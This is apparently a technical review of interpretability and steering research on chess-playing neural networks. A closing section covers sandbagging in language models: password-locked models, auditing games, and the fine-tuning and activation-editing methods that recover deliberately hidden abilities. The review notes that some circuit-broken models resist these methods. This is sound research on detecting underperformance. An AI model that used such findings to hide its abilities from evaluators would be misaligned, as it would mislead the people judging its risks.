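In another version, Balogh and Jelasity trained the model and probe together. The probe then read the board almost perfectly, but they describe the effect on the model's reliability as negligible. That slightly understates the effect on the Lichess model, whose failure rate against the random opponent fell to 34.3% in the same test.

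All of this evidence concerns the last layer, where the model only has to predict the next token and may no longer use the board state. Karvonen changed Chess-GPT's moves by editing its representation of the board in the middle layers, so the model does use the information there.

### Testing causes with activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information at a particular place in the network. The researcher runs the network on one chess position, then on a slightly altered one, and copies one activation from the second run into the first. If the output changes a lot, that activation carried information the network used.

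Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used this method in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) to test whether Leela's network considers future moves. The network has one token per square, which let them patch one square at a time. Leela learned from self-play, so the result may not apply to models of human play.

The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. For each puzzle, a program searched for a small change to the position that greatly affected the strong network's choice of move but hardly affected the weak one's. The aim was to isolate calculation from simple rules of thumb.

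If Leela looks ahead, the square of the later rook move should matter before White moves the knight. Jenner and colleagues measured this by the log odds of the correct first move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Patching the target square of the third move (h4 in the example) at layer 10 lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever square had the largest effect in each puzzle, excluding those directly involved in the first move or the alteration, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

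An attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the square of the third move to that of the first. Setting this single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A separate probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. Most of those puzzles involve a capture on the square of the first move, often after a sacrifice, and the effects were weaker in the others.

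Information may affect the output without determining it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the analysis on 8,648 puzzles in which Leela's network found the solution but then chose another move. The square of the third move still had an unusually large effect. In 63.4% of these puzzles, the correct move was the network's first choice after the last attention step, and the final MLP replaced it with another.

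## Changing play by editing activations

Activation patching needs a second run for every position, whereas a researcher can prepare a steering vector once and reuse it in many games. The procedure has five steps:

1. Obtain a vector that represents the wanted change.
2. Choose the layers and token positions at which to add it.
3. Choose a scale, which sets the size of the change.
4. Add the scaled vector while the model runs.
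5. Check how many of the model's moves are still legal.

### Obtaining a vector

Karvonen built vectors for Chess-GPT in two ways, one of which uses the weights of a trained probe. For example, subtracting the column for "my pawn on c2" should erase that pawn from the model's internal board. The difference between the skill probe's columns for weak and strong players is a skill vector.

The other method needs no probe. Karvonen averaged the model's activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 games by weak players, using turns 25 to 35, and subtracted one average from the other:

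$$v = \bar h_{\text{strong}} - \bar h_{\text{weak}}$$

This vector is called a difference of means. Like the style delta vector, it includes incidental differences between the two groups, such as any difference in the number of pieces left at that stage.

Sandmann and colleagues used gradients to choose their edits to Leela's network. Across 10,000 positions, they calculated which change in the residual stream would most shift the network's output toward moves with a given property, such as reducing the opponent's threats.

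### Adding the vector

With the scale $\alpha$, the edit to an activation $x$ is

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

Karvonen points out that a developer can get the same result by changing a bias, a fixed list of numbers that a layer adds to its output. The MLP at the end of a layer computes $Wa + b$, where $a$ holds its intermediate values and $b$ is the bias. The residual stream after the layer is then

$$x = x^{\text{mid}} + Wa + b$$

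Replacing the bias $b$ with $b + \alpha v$ changes the activation $x$ to $x + \alpha v$. The model adds a bias either way, so the edited model runs exactly as fast as before. The edit changes 512 weights per layer, but subtracting $\alpha v$ from the bias restores them.

The bias is the same at every token, so this shortcut works only for edits that apply throughout the game. It suits a skill vector like Karvonen's, which worked at all stages of the game even though it came from turns 25 to 35. An edit to the board in one position has to target specific tokens.

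The choice of layer matters a great deal for board edits. Karvonen deleted a piece from the 8-layer model's internal board by editing one layer at a time, and measured how many of the model's moves were legal with that piece gone:

| Layer edited | Legal moves on the altered board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
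| 8 | 42.5% |
| 5 to 8 together | 90.4% |

Editing the last layer has almost no effect, because no later layer can use the changed board to choose a move. Editing the first two layers is worse than no edit, probably because the model has not yet computed the board there and the vector only disrupts its processing.

Editing several layers is also more reliable because later layers can undo a single edit. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board at layer 5, the next layer flipped it back. Repeating the edit in later layers kept the disc flipped. Each extra edit adds to the total change, so Karvonen used a smaller scale factor when editing more layers.

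### Choosing the scale

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* (2024), an earlier account of the same work, Karvonen reports that if the scale is too small, the model makes the same moves as before, including moves with the deleted piece. If the scale is too large, the model produces random characters instead of chess moves.

Davis and colleagues set the size of the edit with a rule. For a vector $u$, they use

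$$x' = x + \gamma u, \qquad \gamma = \eta\,\frac{\lVert \text{LayerNorm}(x)\rVert}{\lVert u\rVert}$$

Dividing by $\lVert u\rVert$ removes the vector's length, so only its direction matters. LayerNorm rescales an activation before the next part of the network uses it, giving its numbers a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, apart from some learned adjustments. Each activation in this model has 768 numbers, so its length after normalisation is about $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. With the chosen factor of $\eta = 0.5$, the edit moves the activation by about $0.5 \times 27.7 \approx 13.9$. Much smaller factors had little or no effect, while factors above 5, which give steps longer than about 139, produced nonsense.

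Because normalised activations all have about the same length, this rule gives a step of nearly the same size at every layer, even if the residual stream vectors are much longer in some layers. Sandmann and colleagues instead multiply the strength by the average length of the activations at each layer, so a strength of 0.5 means a step half that length.

The best scale also depends on how far the game has gone. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested factors from 0 to 2 on the first 25 moves of 500 games. The best factor at move $x$ was approximately

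$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x}$$

The factor is 0.56 at move 1, 0.39 at move 2 and 0.30 from about move 5. The range of factors that worked was narrow and shrank as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar suspect that each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream, and that later activations hold finer detail, which a large edit can overwrite.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why very large edits produce gibberish. As $\alpha$ grows, the added vector becomes much larger than the original activation. LayerNorm then shrinks the sum back to its usual length, which leaves almost nothing of the original:

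$$\text{logits} \to \text{LayerNorm}(v)\,W_{\text{out}}^\top$$

Here $W_{\text{out}}$ is the model's final output map. The input no longer appears in the formula, so the model would give the same probabilities after any sequence of moves. This limit applies when the edit covers every token.

They also proved, for a simplified model that fits its training data perfectly, that a small edit of scale $\alpha$ raises cross-entropy in proportion to $\alpha^2$, so doubling the scale makes the increase about four times as large. In their tests on eleven language models, steering in either direction also raised cross-entropy. A skill vector that helps Chess-GPT win could therefore still make it worse at predicting ordinary human games.

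Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend choosing the scale in two steps. The researcher first finds the largest scale at which the output still depends on the input and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. The researcher then chooses the scale below this maximum that has the strongest effect while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. Karvonen's requirement that over 98% of moves stay legal is one such limit.

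### Chess-GPT's skill vector

Karvonen tested the difference-of-means skill vector against Stockfish's lowest level, rated at about 1300, in 5,000 games per condition. Half of the conditions began with 20 random moves. The win rates count a draw as half a win:

| Model and start of the game | No edit | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
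| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The Elo formula implies that adding the vector to the 16-layer model raises its rating by only about 23 points in games from the normal starting position, while subtracting it lowers the rating by about 490. In games that start after random moves, adding it raises the rating by about 230 points.

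The gain of 2.7 percentage points from the normal start is uncertain by up to 1.8 points either way. Karvonen also reports the best of the settings tried, so some of this gain may be luck. But the 8-layer model gained 5.2 points, so luck is unlikely to explain everything. Karvonen suggests that the gains are small because the average player in the training data is rated 1690, above the model's own level. So in a normal game, the model is already predicting the moves of stronger players.

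Karvonen concludes that difference-of-means vectors worked better than probe vectors in all the skill tests. The published win rates support this only for strengthening the model. After random moves, the probe vector reached a win rate of 42.2% with 16 layers and 24.7% with 8, both lower than with the difference of means. The probe vector was better at weakening the model, reducing the win rate to 7.9% with 16 layers and 3.8% with 8, also lower than with the difference of means.

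### Why random openings make the model play badly

According to Karvonen, the skill vector produces a large gain after random moves because a game with 20 random moves looks like one between weak players. A model trained to predict the next move should then predict weak moves, and the vector counteracts this. The skill probe labelled nearly all such games low-skill, which supports the explanation, though the probe had only two possible labels. The vector also improved play without any new training, so the model must already have been capable of better moves in these positions.

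In a control test of 5,000 games per condition, Stockfish level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 both from the normal start and after 20 random moves. This is evidence against the possibility that random moves could change the results of any match by making the starting position more or less even. If they had only evened out the players' chances, the 16-layer model's score would also have moved toward 50%, but it fell to 16.7%.

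More seriously, the vector restores only about half of the lost performance. The 16-layer model's win rate fell by 52.9 percentage points after random moves, and the vector recovered 26.5 of them. Karvonen couldn't tell whether a better edit would recover the rest or whether the model handles unfamiliar positions badly. Balogh and Jelasity found that similar models make far more illegal moves after random openings, which suggests that unfamiliar positions are part of the problem. If the model's internal board has a piece on the wrong square, a skill vector is unlikely to correct it.

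The vector might also help for a reason unrelated to the model's estimate of skill. Random vectors would be a useful control here. Sandmann and colleagues used 50 random vectors as controls and tuned the strength of each as they did for the real ones, so that luck in tuning could help both.

Imitation of weak players is therefore a good explanation for part of the drop, but probably not for all of it.

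### Deleting a piece from the internal board

Deleting a random piece in a board edit leaves most moves legal, so Karvonen deleted the piece that the model was about to move.

Suppose the model's most likely move is a pawn from c2 to c3. Karvonen removed that pawn from a copy of the board and subtracted the "my pawn on c2" vector from the model's activations, without changing the text of the game. The model then produced five moves at a temperature of 1. Over 5,000 positions, the shares of legal moves were:

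| Model | Legal on the real board | Legal on the altered board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, with edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, with edit | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without the edit, most moves are illegal on the altered board because the model usually still moves the deleted pawn. The edit raises the share of legal moves from about 41% to 92% in the larger model. This is strong evidence that the model uses its internal board to choose moves.

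The fall to 85.4% on the real board is partly a sign that the edit worked. If White has a queen on d3, moving it to c2 is legal once the pawn there is erased, but illegal on the real board, where the pawn still occupies that square. Even a perfect edit would lead to some moves like this.

The edit is still far from perfect. If errors were independent, a 92% legal-move rate would mean that all five moves were legal in only about 66% of positions. In Othello, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues' edit to erase a disc reduced the average number of wrong predictions from 2.73 to 0.02.

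Deleting the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct when Karvonen read the board with probes. Overlapping directions could cause this. Subtracting $\alpha v$ changes the score of another probe direction $w$ by

$$-\alpha\,(v \cdot w)$$

Erasing the vector for a pawn on c2 leaves the one for a pawn on d2 unaffected only if the two are perpendicular. If they point partly the same way, erasing one weakens the other.

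Karvonen tried several ways to improve the edit. Adding the vector for an empty square, as well as subtracting the pawn, made the results worse. So did changing the activations by gradient descent until the probe read the square as empty. Another method chose a different scale for each position, so that the probe's score for the deleted piece would fall to a fixed target:

$$s = \frac{A \cdot P - t}{V \cdot P}$$

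Here $A$ is the activation, $P$ the probe direction, $V$ the vector to subtract and $t$ the target. If the score is 6, the target is −10 and each unit of $V$ lowers the score by 2, then the scale is 8. Choosing the scale this way was 1 to 2 percentage points worse than using one scale everywhere.

When Karvonen instead tried many scales for each position and kept one that gave legal moves, about 98% of the moves were legal. This isn't practical, because choosing the scale requires checking whether the moves are legal. But it suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the choice of scale rather than the vector.

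### Probe vectors compared with SAE vectors

Davis and colleagues compared probe vectors with vectors from sparse autoencoders. Their measure is the total probability that the model gives to legal tokens. If $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$ and $G_B$ is the set of tokens that can form part of a legal move on board $B$, then

$$P(y \mid B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v$$

In one position from Davis and Sukthankar, the model gave a 76.4% probability to moving White's e4 pawn. Deleting that pawn from the board makes those moves illegal, so at most 23.6% of the original probability was on legal moves. After they edited the activations to match the board without the pawn, the model gave 39% to moving the d2 pawn and 30% to moving the g1 knight, which put at least 69% on legal moves.

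This measure uses the model's full distribution, so it has no sampling noise. But it counts a terrible legal move as much as a good one, so it can't show whether the edited model still plays well.

Davis and colleagues also deleted the piece that the model was about to move. The probability of a legal move on the altered board averaged 88.8% with probe vectors and just above 41% with SAE vectors. Davis and colleagues call these averages success rates of 88% and 41%, but they don't measure the share of edits that succeeded. The unedited model already scores 41.0%, because it gives some probability to moves with other pieces. The SAE edits therefore barely raised the probability, while the probe edits closed about four fifths of the gap between 41% and 100%. The SAE improvement was statistically significant, but with over 400,000 edits, even a trivial difference would be.

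Probe edits might have worked slightly better with a smaller scale factor. Davis and colleagues used 0.5. The earlier study found that about 0.3 was best after the first few moves, and it reached an average of 92%.

Two controls show that the direction of the vector matters. A random vector of the same length left the model's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe vector. Adding the model's own activation from six tokens later in the game reduced the probability on moves legal on the current board to 55%, and put only 62% on moves legal on the later board.

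Probe vectors can also change several squares at once. After 1.e4 d5, the model gave a 75.8% probability to capturing Black's pawn. Davis and colleagues added a combined vector that put this pawn back on d7 and moved Black's e7 pawn to e5, where it blocks White's e4 pawn. The model then gave a 76% probability to moving the d2 pawn and almost none to moving the e4 pawn.

SAEs lose some information. When Davis and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, cross-entropy rose by an average of 0.25. Only about 14 of the 12,288 features were active at a time. But they think the main problem is features that combine unrelated parts of the board, because subtracting such a feature can't cleanly remove a single piece.

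The way the vectors were built may also be part of the problem. One of the two SAE vectors is a difference of means of the SAE's features. Positions with a bishop still on c1 tend to come earlier in the game, so this vector may represent the stage of the game as well as the bishop. Testing an ordinary difference of means, without the SAE, would help separate the two causes. SAE features can work for other purposes. Jiao and colleagues used them to improve Maia-2's moves.

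### Diagnosing a failed edit

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No effect: the model makes the same moves as before | The scale is too small, the edit comes too late, a later layer undoes it, or the vector doesn't match anything the model uses | Raise the scale, edit several middle layers, and compare the result with a random vector |
| Illegal moves on both the real and the altered board | The scale is too large for this stage of the game, or the edit comes before the model has worked out the board | Lower the scale or move the edit to a later layer |
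| Illegal moves on the real board only | The edit may be working, since some moves depend on the deleted piece being gone | Judge the moves by the altered board |
| Gibberish, or the same output in every game | The vector is so large that little of the original activation remains | Lower the scale sharply, especially when editing many layers |
| The wrong piece is affected | The directions for different pieces overlap, or a difference of means includes other properties of the games | Read all 64 squares with probes after the edit, and try a probe vector or a smaller scale |

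## Whether a model playing weakly still holds stronger knowledge

Adding a skill vector makes Chess-GPT play better without any new training, so at least some of its weak moves don't come from a lack of ability. Maia-2 allows a cleaner test because a researcher can change the rating input while keeping the position and weights fixed. In November 2026, Jiao and colleagues used it to compare two explanations for the model's weaker play at low ratings. The first is that the model's activations contain less information about the relevant chess concepts at low ratings. The second is that the activations contain this information at every rating, but the rating changes how it affects the choice of move.

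Suppose a bishop on e5 is under attack and the model, set to play at a rating of 1100, leaves it there. If the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, a probe should detect the threat from the activations as accurately at 1100 as at 2000, whereas missing knowledge should make the probe less accurate at 1100.

### Positions where a blunder becomes the best move

Jiao and colleagues ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at each of its 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the 2.28 million positions where the model's top move changes from a worse move to Stockfish's best move as the rating rises, and never changes back. From these, they kept the 1,147,280 where the model's top move at the lowest setting is a blunder.

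In all of these positions, the unaltered model is therefore wrong at the lowest rating setting and right at the highest. This leaves a large gap to explain, but it also limits the results to problems that Maia-2 can solve at a high enough rating.

A program labelled the positions for 172 concepts, using only the current board:

- 128 concern threats to pieces, such as whether the opponent has a piece on e5 with more attackers than defenders. There is one for each square and each side.
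- 23 concern the arrangement of the pieces, such as a pair of bishops or a possible capture on a key square.
- 17 concern forks and pins (a pinned piece can't move without exposing its king).
- 4 concern the safety of the kings and queens.

These concepts are relevant to the mistakes. In 93.6% of the positions, the low-rating move fails to deal with at least one concept that the high-rating move handles correctly.

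### What the probes read at each rating

Jiao and colleagues trained 3,784 linear probes, two for each combination of concept and rating, one on the residual stream after the first transformer block and one after the second. Average accuracy was 96.0% after the first block and 95.9% after the second, and it hardly changed with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation across the 11 ratings was 0.57 percentage points.

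Training a separate probe for each rating could hide a change in how the model represents a concept, since each probe can adapt to its own rating. The researchers therefore also tested each probe on activations from the other ratings. Average accuracy was still 95.6% and 95.4% for the two blocks. The hardest transfer, from the highest rating to the lowest, gave 93.2% and 92.8%. The representation changes slightly with the rating, but the concepts can still be read in almost the same way.

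Each probe's data contained equal numbers of positions with and without the concept, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Jiao and colleagues give no figures for an untrained network or for probes on the raw board. Karvonen's probes classified about 75% of squares correctly even on a network with random weights, so part of the 96% may come from input information that any network would pass along. This matters less when comparing ratings, because the comparison uses the same positions for every rating.

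A bigger problem is that Maia-2's convolutional blocks don't use the rating, and the residual stream carries their output forward. If these blocks already encode which pieces are under threat, a probe could detect this at every rating, almost regardless of what the transformer blocks do. Probing the tokens before the first transformer block would show how much of the probe's accuracy comes from the convolutional blocks.

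The choice of concepts also makes a stable result across ratings more likely. When Maia-2's developers probed an earlier set of concepts, the results for the bishop pair and a possible capture of the queen, which are also among the 172, did not depend on the rating. But Stockfish's overall evaluation of a middlegame position was easier to read from the model at higher ratings, and harder to read after the transformer blocks than before them. Some knowledge that matters for strong play may therefore become less available at low ratings, even if knowledge of individual threats does not.

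### Retraining only the last layer

Jiao and colleagues next tested whether low-rating activations can support better moves. They retrained only Maia-2's policy head, the linear layer that turns 1,024 numbers into a score for each move, and froze the rest of the model. The policy head has about 1.9 million weights, or 8.2% of the model's total. The frozen layers produce the same activations as before, so the probe results can't change.

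They trained a separate head for each of 71 concepts that had at least 500 suitable positions. A position was suitable if the concept was present, the best move dealt with it, and the model's move at the lowest rating ignored it and was a blunder. They trained on each position at all 11 ratings, always with the best move as the correct answer.

The table shows how often the model chose the best move in positions not used in training. It also includes a second experiment, in which the researchers amplified SAE features instead of retraining the model.

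| Rating setting | Unaltered model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

With the retrained heads, the rating makes little difference to accuracy. At the ratings where the unaltered model still chose a wrong move, the blunder rate fell from 52.5% to 8.0%, and the share of moves that ignored the concept fell from 93.7% to 4.1%. The published bands stop at 1999; at 2000 and above, the unaltered model is always right because of how the researchers selected the positions, so retraining could not improve it there.

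### What the retraining adds and what it recovers

The training supplied the right answers, so the heads may have learned something new. Jiao and colleagues argue that a linear layer can only reweight what the activations already contain, so the better decisions must have been available in the low-rating activations.

They also tested two other explanations. The first is that a head may have become a stronger player in general. To check this, they applied each head to positions selected for other concepts. From 1200 upwards, these mismatched heads did worse on average than the unaltered model. The second is that a head may have learned special corrections for low-rating activations. To check this, they trained new heads only on activations from the highest rating. These heads still chose the best move 80.0% of the time in the lowest band, and their accuracy was within 2.9 percentage points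 of the original heads' in every band.

The second result is good evidence that the useful information has nearly the same form at low and high ratings. But the reply about linear layers is weaker than it seems. A plain list of the pieces on the board also contains all the information needed to find the best move, so what matters is how much computation remains, and 1.9 million trainable weights can do a fair amount of it.

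The selection of positions may have made that work easy. The researchers kept only positions where the best move deals with the concept. If the concept is an underdefended enemy piece on e5, a move deals with it by capturing the piece, so the right answer should always be a capture on e5. A head could learn to prefer such captures, and would then only have to choose which piece makes the capture. This preference would transfer from high ratings to low ones, and it would lead to bad moves in positions about something else. Jiao and colleagues take the failure on other concepts as a sign that each concept has its own route to the choice of move, but a preference for captures on one square would produce the same pattern. A program that makes a random legal capture on the relevant square would be a useful baseline.

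Accuracy alone can't settle how much a model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information from the training examples ends up in the model and helps with new ones. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples, then

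$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

Suppose training lowers the loss of two models from 2 bits per position to 0.5. The first model improves all at once after 4 examples, and the second does so after 1,000. The excess description length is 4 × 1.5 = 6 bits for the first model and 1,500 bits for the second, although their final accuracy may be identical. Training probably brought out an existing ability in the first model and taught the second a new one.

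Research on language models supports this use of the measure. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that a few bits, often from a single example, can bring out much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of a performance gap. The case for unused knowledge in Maia-2 would be much stronger if its heads reached 80% after training on a handful of positions, or with only a few adjustable weights.

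### Amplifying features the model already has

The SAE experiment answers part of this objection, because it leaves all the weights alone. Jiao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the output of the MLP in Maia-2's second transformer block. For each concept, they ranked the features by how well each one distinguished positions with the concept from positions without it. They then multiplied the activity of the top features by a factor $\alpha$:

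$$\tilde f_j = \alpha f_j$$

and put the resulting vector back into the network. A feature with an activity of zero stays at zero, so this edit can strengthen only what the model has already detected at that rating.

The edit uses the correct moves only to choose its settings. For each concept and rating, the researchers tried every combination of five feature counts (1 to 20) and four factors (2 to 20), and kept the one with which the model most often played the best move on the training positions. Choosing one of 20 combinations gives the edit at most $\log_2 20 \approx 4.3$ bits of information about the correct moves, far less than retraining can add to a layer.

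Even so, the edit nearly tripled accuracy in the lowest band. Random features with settings tuned the same way barely helped. The blunder rate fell to 32.1% with the concept features and to 47.3% with the random ones. After steering, the original probes were on average 0.86 percentage points more accurate, so the edit left the measured concepts about as readable as before.

The smaller improvement from steering is thus better evidence of unused knowledge than the larger one from retraining. But the improvement still depends on the researchers, who knew which concept the best move dealt with and amplified it. This is like telling a chess student to look at the piece on e5. A student who then finds the right move understood the threat but had given it too little weight. In an ordinary game, nobody gives that hint, and amplifying the wrong concept could easily make the model play worse.

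Jiao and colleagues conclude that their results mainly support the idea that the model has knowledge it doesn't use when playing weakly, but don't rule out other effects of the rating. They also point out that success in the last layer doesn't mean the rating normally acts there.

### Why higher ratings can still use deeper heads

Litman's study of Maia-3, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that attention heads in later layers influence a move more when the rating is high. This may seem to conflict with the Maia-2 results, because if later heads compute something new at high ratings, the low-rating activations should lack it.

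The two studies measured different things. Jiao and colleagues tested whether a probe can read a concept, while Litman tested how much removing a particular head changes a move's score. A probe can read a threat at a rating of 700 even if the threat has little effect on the score of the move that exploits it. The growing influence of the later heads fits this explanation well.

The Maia-2 study's concepts include forks already on the board, whereas Litman studied moves that would create one. One of Maia-3's later heads seems to connect a valuable piece with squares from which a knight could fork it. If the model computes this fully only at high ratings, its weaker play would come partly from missing information about the next move, even if every current threat were still readable.

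The Maia-2 experiments can't test this, because all 172 concepts describe the current position. Jiao and colleagues leave planning over several moves to future work. Probing Maia-3 at each layer and rating for forks that are one move away would be a good start. The answer might still differ for Maia-2, which has only two transformer blocks for such calculations.

### Low scores in capability evaluations

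Developers and governments test language models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, and may take a low score as reassurance. But a low score can mislead, just as testing Maia-2 only at 1100 would lead someone to underestimate what the same weights can do at 2000. Jiao and colleagues recommend testing models under varied conditions, including different instructions and roles, and checking whether small interventions reveal better performance.

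Maia-2 is trained to predict what a player at the given rating would do, so a blunder is often the correct output at 1100. Nothing in the study suggests deliberate concealment. Jiao and colleagues say their results don't show concealment in language models either, or that language models adapt to a requested skill level in the same way.

Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. To study how well evaluators could overcome it, researchers build models with known hidden abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) introduced the usual method, which is to fine-tune a language model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. The model's score with the password then shows how much ability it still has when the password is absent.

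Fine-tuning on correct answers often recovers much of the hidden ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But some models that weren't sandbagging also improved, so improvement after training doesn't prove sandbagging. One sandbagging model gained about 35 percentage points from training, while the password that unlocked its hidden ability raised its score by only 13 points, so unlocking alone can't explain the whole gain. Maia-2's retrained heads present the same difficulty.

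Results from 2026 are more mixed. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a few examples recovered much of the lost accuracy in models prompted to underperform, but results varied widely from run to run. Fine-tuning recovered little on some password-locked models.

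Editing activations has become a serious alternative to fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on models with hidden abilities and found that steering failed where fine-tuning worked. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) overturned part of that conclusion. Its method sets one component of the activations to the value it has when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed vector. On eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning. It failed on "circuit-broken" models, whose extra training disrupts their internal activations each time they run.

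A low score can also come from a shallow change near the output. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, fine-tuned language models on a weaker model's answers to lower their test scores to chosen levels. On multiple-choice questions, up to 97% of the new errors were the same answer letter. Undoing one nearly constant shift in the models' scores for the answer letters recovered 52% to 59% of the lost accuracy. A naturally weaker model spread its errors much more evenly across the letters, so the pattern of errors can help distinguish it from a model fine-tuned to score lower.

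In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers made the models underperform through training or instructions. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they developed in training.

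## Comparing fine-tuning with activation steering, and measuring side effects

Jiao and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison in chess with their work on Maia-2, where retraining the last layer improved weak play far more than amplifying features did. Language-model researchers have compared many more methods on the same models and targets. In 2026, several groups also measured the side effects of successful methods.

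### When a weight change equals an activation change

Adding a fixed steering vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias, but fine-tuning mostly changes weight matrices, whose effect depends on the activation they multiply. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) worked out how far an activation edit can reproduce a weight change.

Their derivation starts with the MLP in a single transformer block. A simple MLP multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W_1$, applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each number, and multiplies the result by a matrix $W_2$:

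$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\phi(a), \qquad a = W_1 h$$

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector $\Delta h$ to the input. This changes $a$ by $W_1\Delta h$. For a small change, $\phi(a)$ shifts by its slope $\phi'(a)$ times that amount, so the output changes by approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} \approx W_2\big[\phi'(a) \odot (W_1\,\Delta h)\big]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Fine-tuning leaves $h$ alone and changes the matrices by $\Delta W_1$ and $\Delta W_2$. The output then changes by approximately

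$$\Delta_{\text{fine-tune}} \approx W_2\big[\phi'(a) \odot (\Delta W_1\,h)\big] + \Delta W_2\,\phi(a)$$

The terms in brackets match if $W_1\Delta h = \Delta W_1 h$. The last term, $\Delta W_2\,\phi(a)$, has no direct counterpart in the edit. Adding the vector after the MLP solves this because the edit can then change the output directly. Adila and colleagues derive the result for the gated MLPs of current language models, which have two input matrices instead of one, but the leftover term has the same form.

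The MLP contributes only part of what leaves a block. In a Llama model, its output was 40–70% as large as the block's, and fine-tuning can also change the attention heads. Adila and colleagues therefore edit the residual stream after the whole block. The edit that exactly reproduces fine-tuning at that point is

$$\Delta h = h_{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_{\text{base}}$$

This difference varies from token to token, so one fixed vector can't match it in general. Their method instead trains a small adapter at every layer, which computes the edit from the activation:

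$$h' = h + B\,(C h)$$

The matrix $C$ compresses the activation to eight numbers, and $B$ expands them back to full size. The original weights stay frozen, so this counts as activation steering, but it needs training data and gradient descent just as LoRA does.

Across four models and six tasks, these adapters came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average, while training at most 0.04% as many parameters. When a single fixed vector was trained for each layer instead, the average gap was 1.7 to 4.7 points. LoRA was 1.7 points better than the adapters on one of the four models, Qwen 3 4B, although the abstract says that the adapters consistently beat LoRA.

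### What each method can do alone

Adila and colleagues also show that each kind of change can produce functions that the other can't. They write a block as $x + W F(x)$, where $x$ is the residual stream as it enters and $F(x)$ stands for the features that the MLP computes. They hold $F$ fixed and compare two changes:

$$\text{fine-tuning: } x + (W+\Delta W)F(x), \qquad \text{steering: } (I+A)\big(x + W F(x)\big)$$

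Fine-tuning $W$ leaves $x$ unchanged. The activation edit uses a learned matrix $A$ to change $x$, but it has to apply the same change to $WF(x)$.

For example, let $x$ be a single number, let $F(x)$ be ReLU, and let $W=1$. The block outputs −1 for $x=-1$ and 2 for $x=1$. Suppose the desired outputs are −3 and 3. Changing $W$ can't change the −1, because $F(-1)=0$. Multiplying the output by a constant can turn −1 into −3, but it also turns 2 into 6. Doing both, by setting $W$ to 0 and tripling the output, gives −3 and 3.

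The proof covers only one block with fixed features. In a full network, fine-tuning can also change the features, the attention heads and every later block, so the difference may be much smaller.

Training a LoRA adapter and an activation adapter together should therefore allow more than either does alone. At first it hardly helped, because early in training both adapters learned to write in nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues fixed this by removing from the activation adapter's output every direction that the LoRA adapter already uses:

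$$B \to (I - VV^\top)\,B$$

Here the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span LoRA's output directions.

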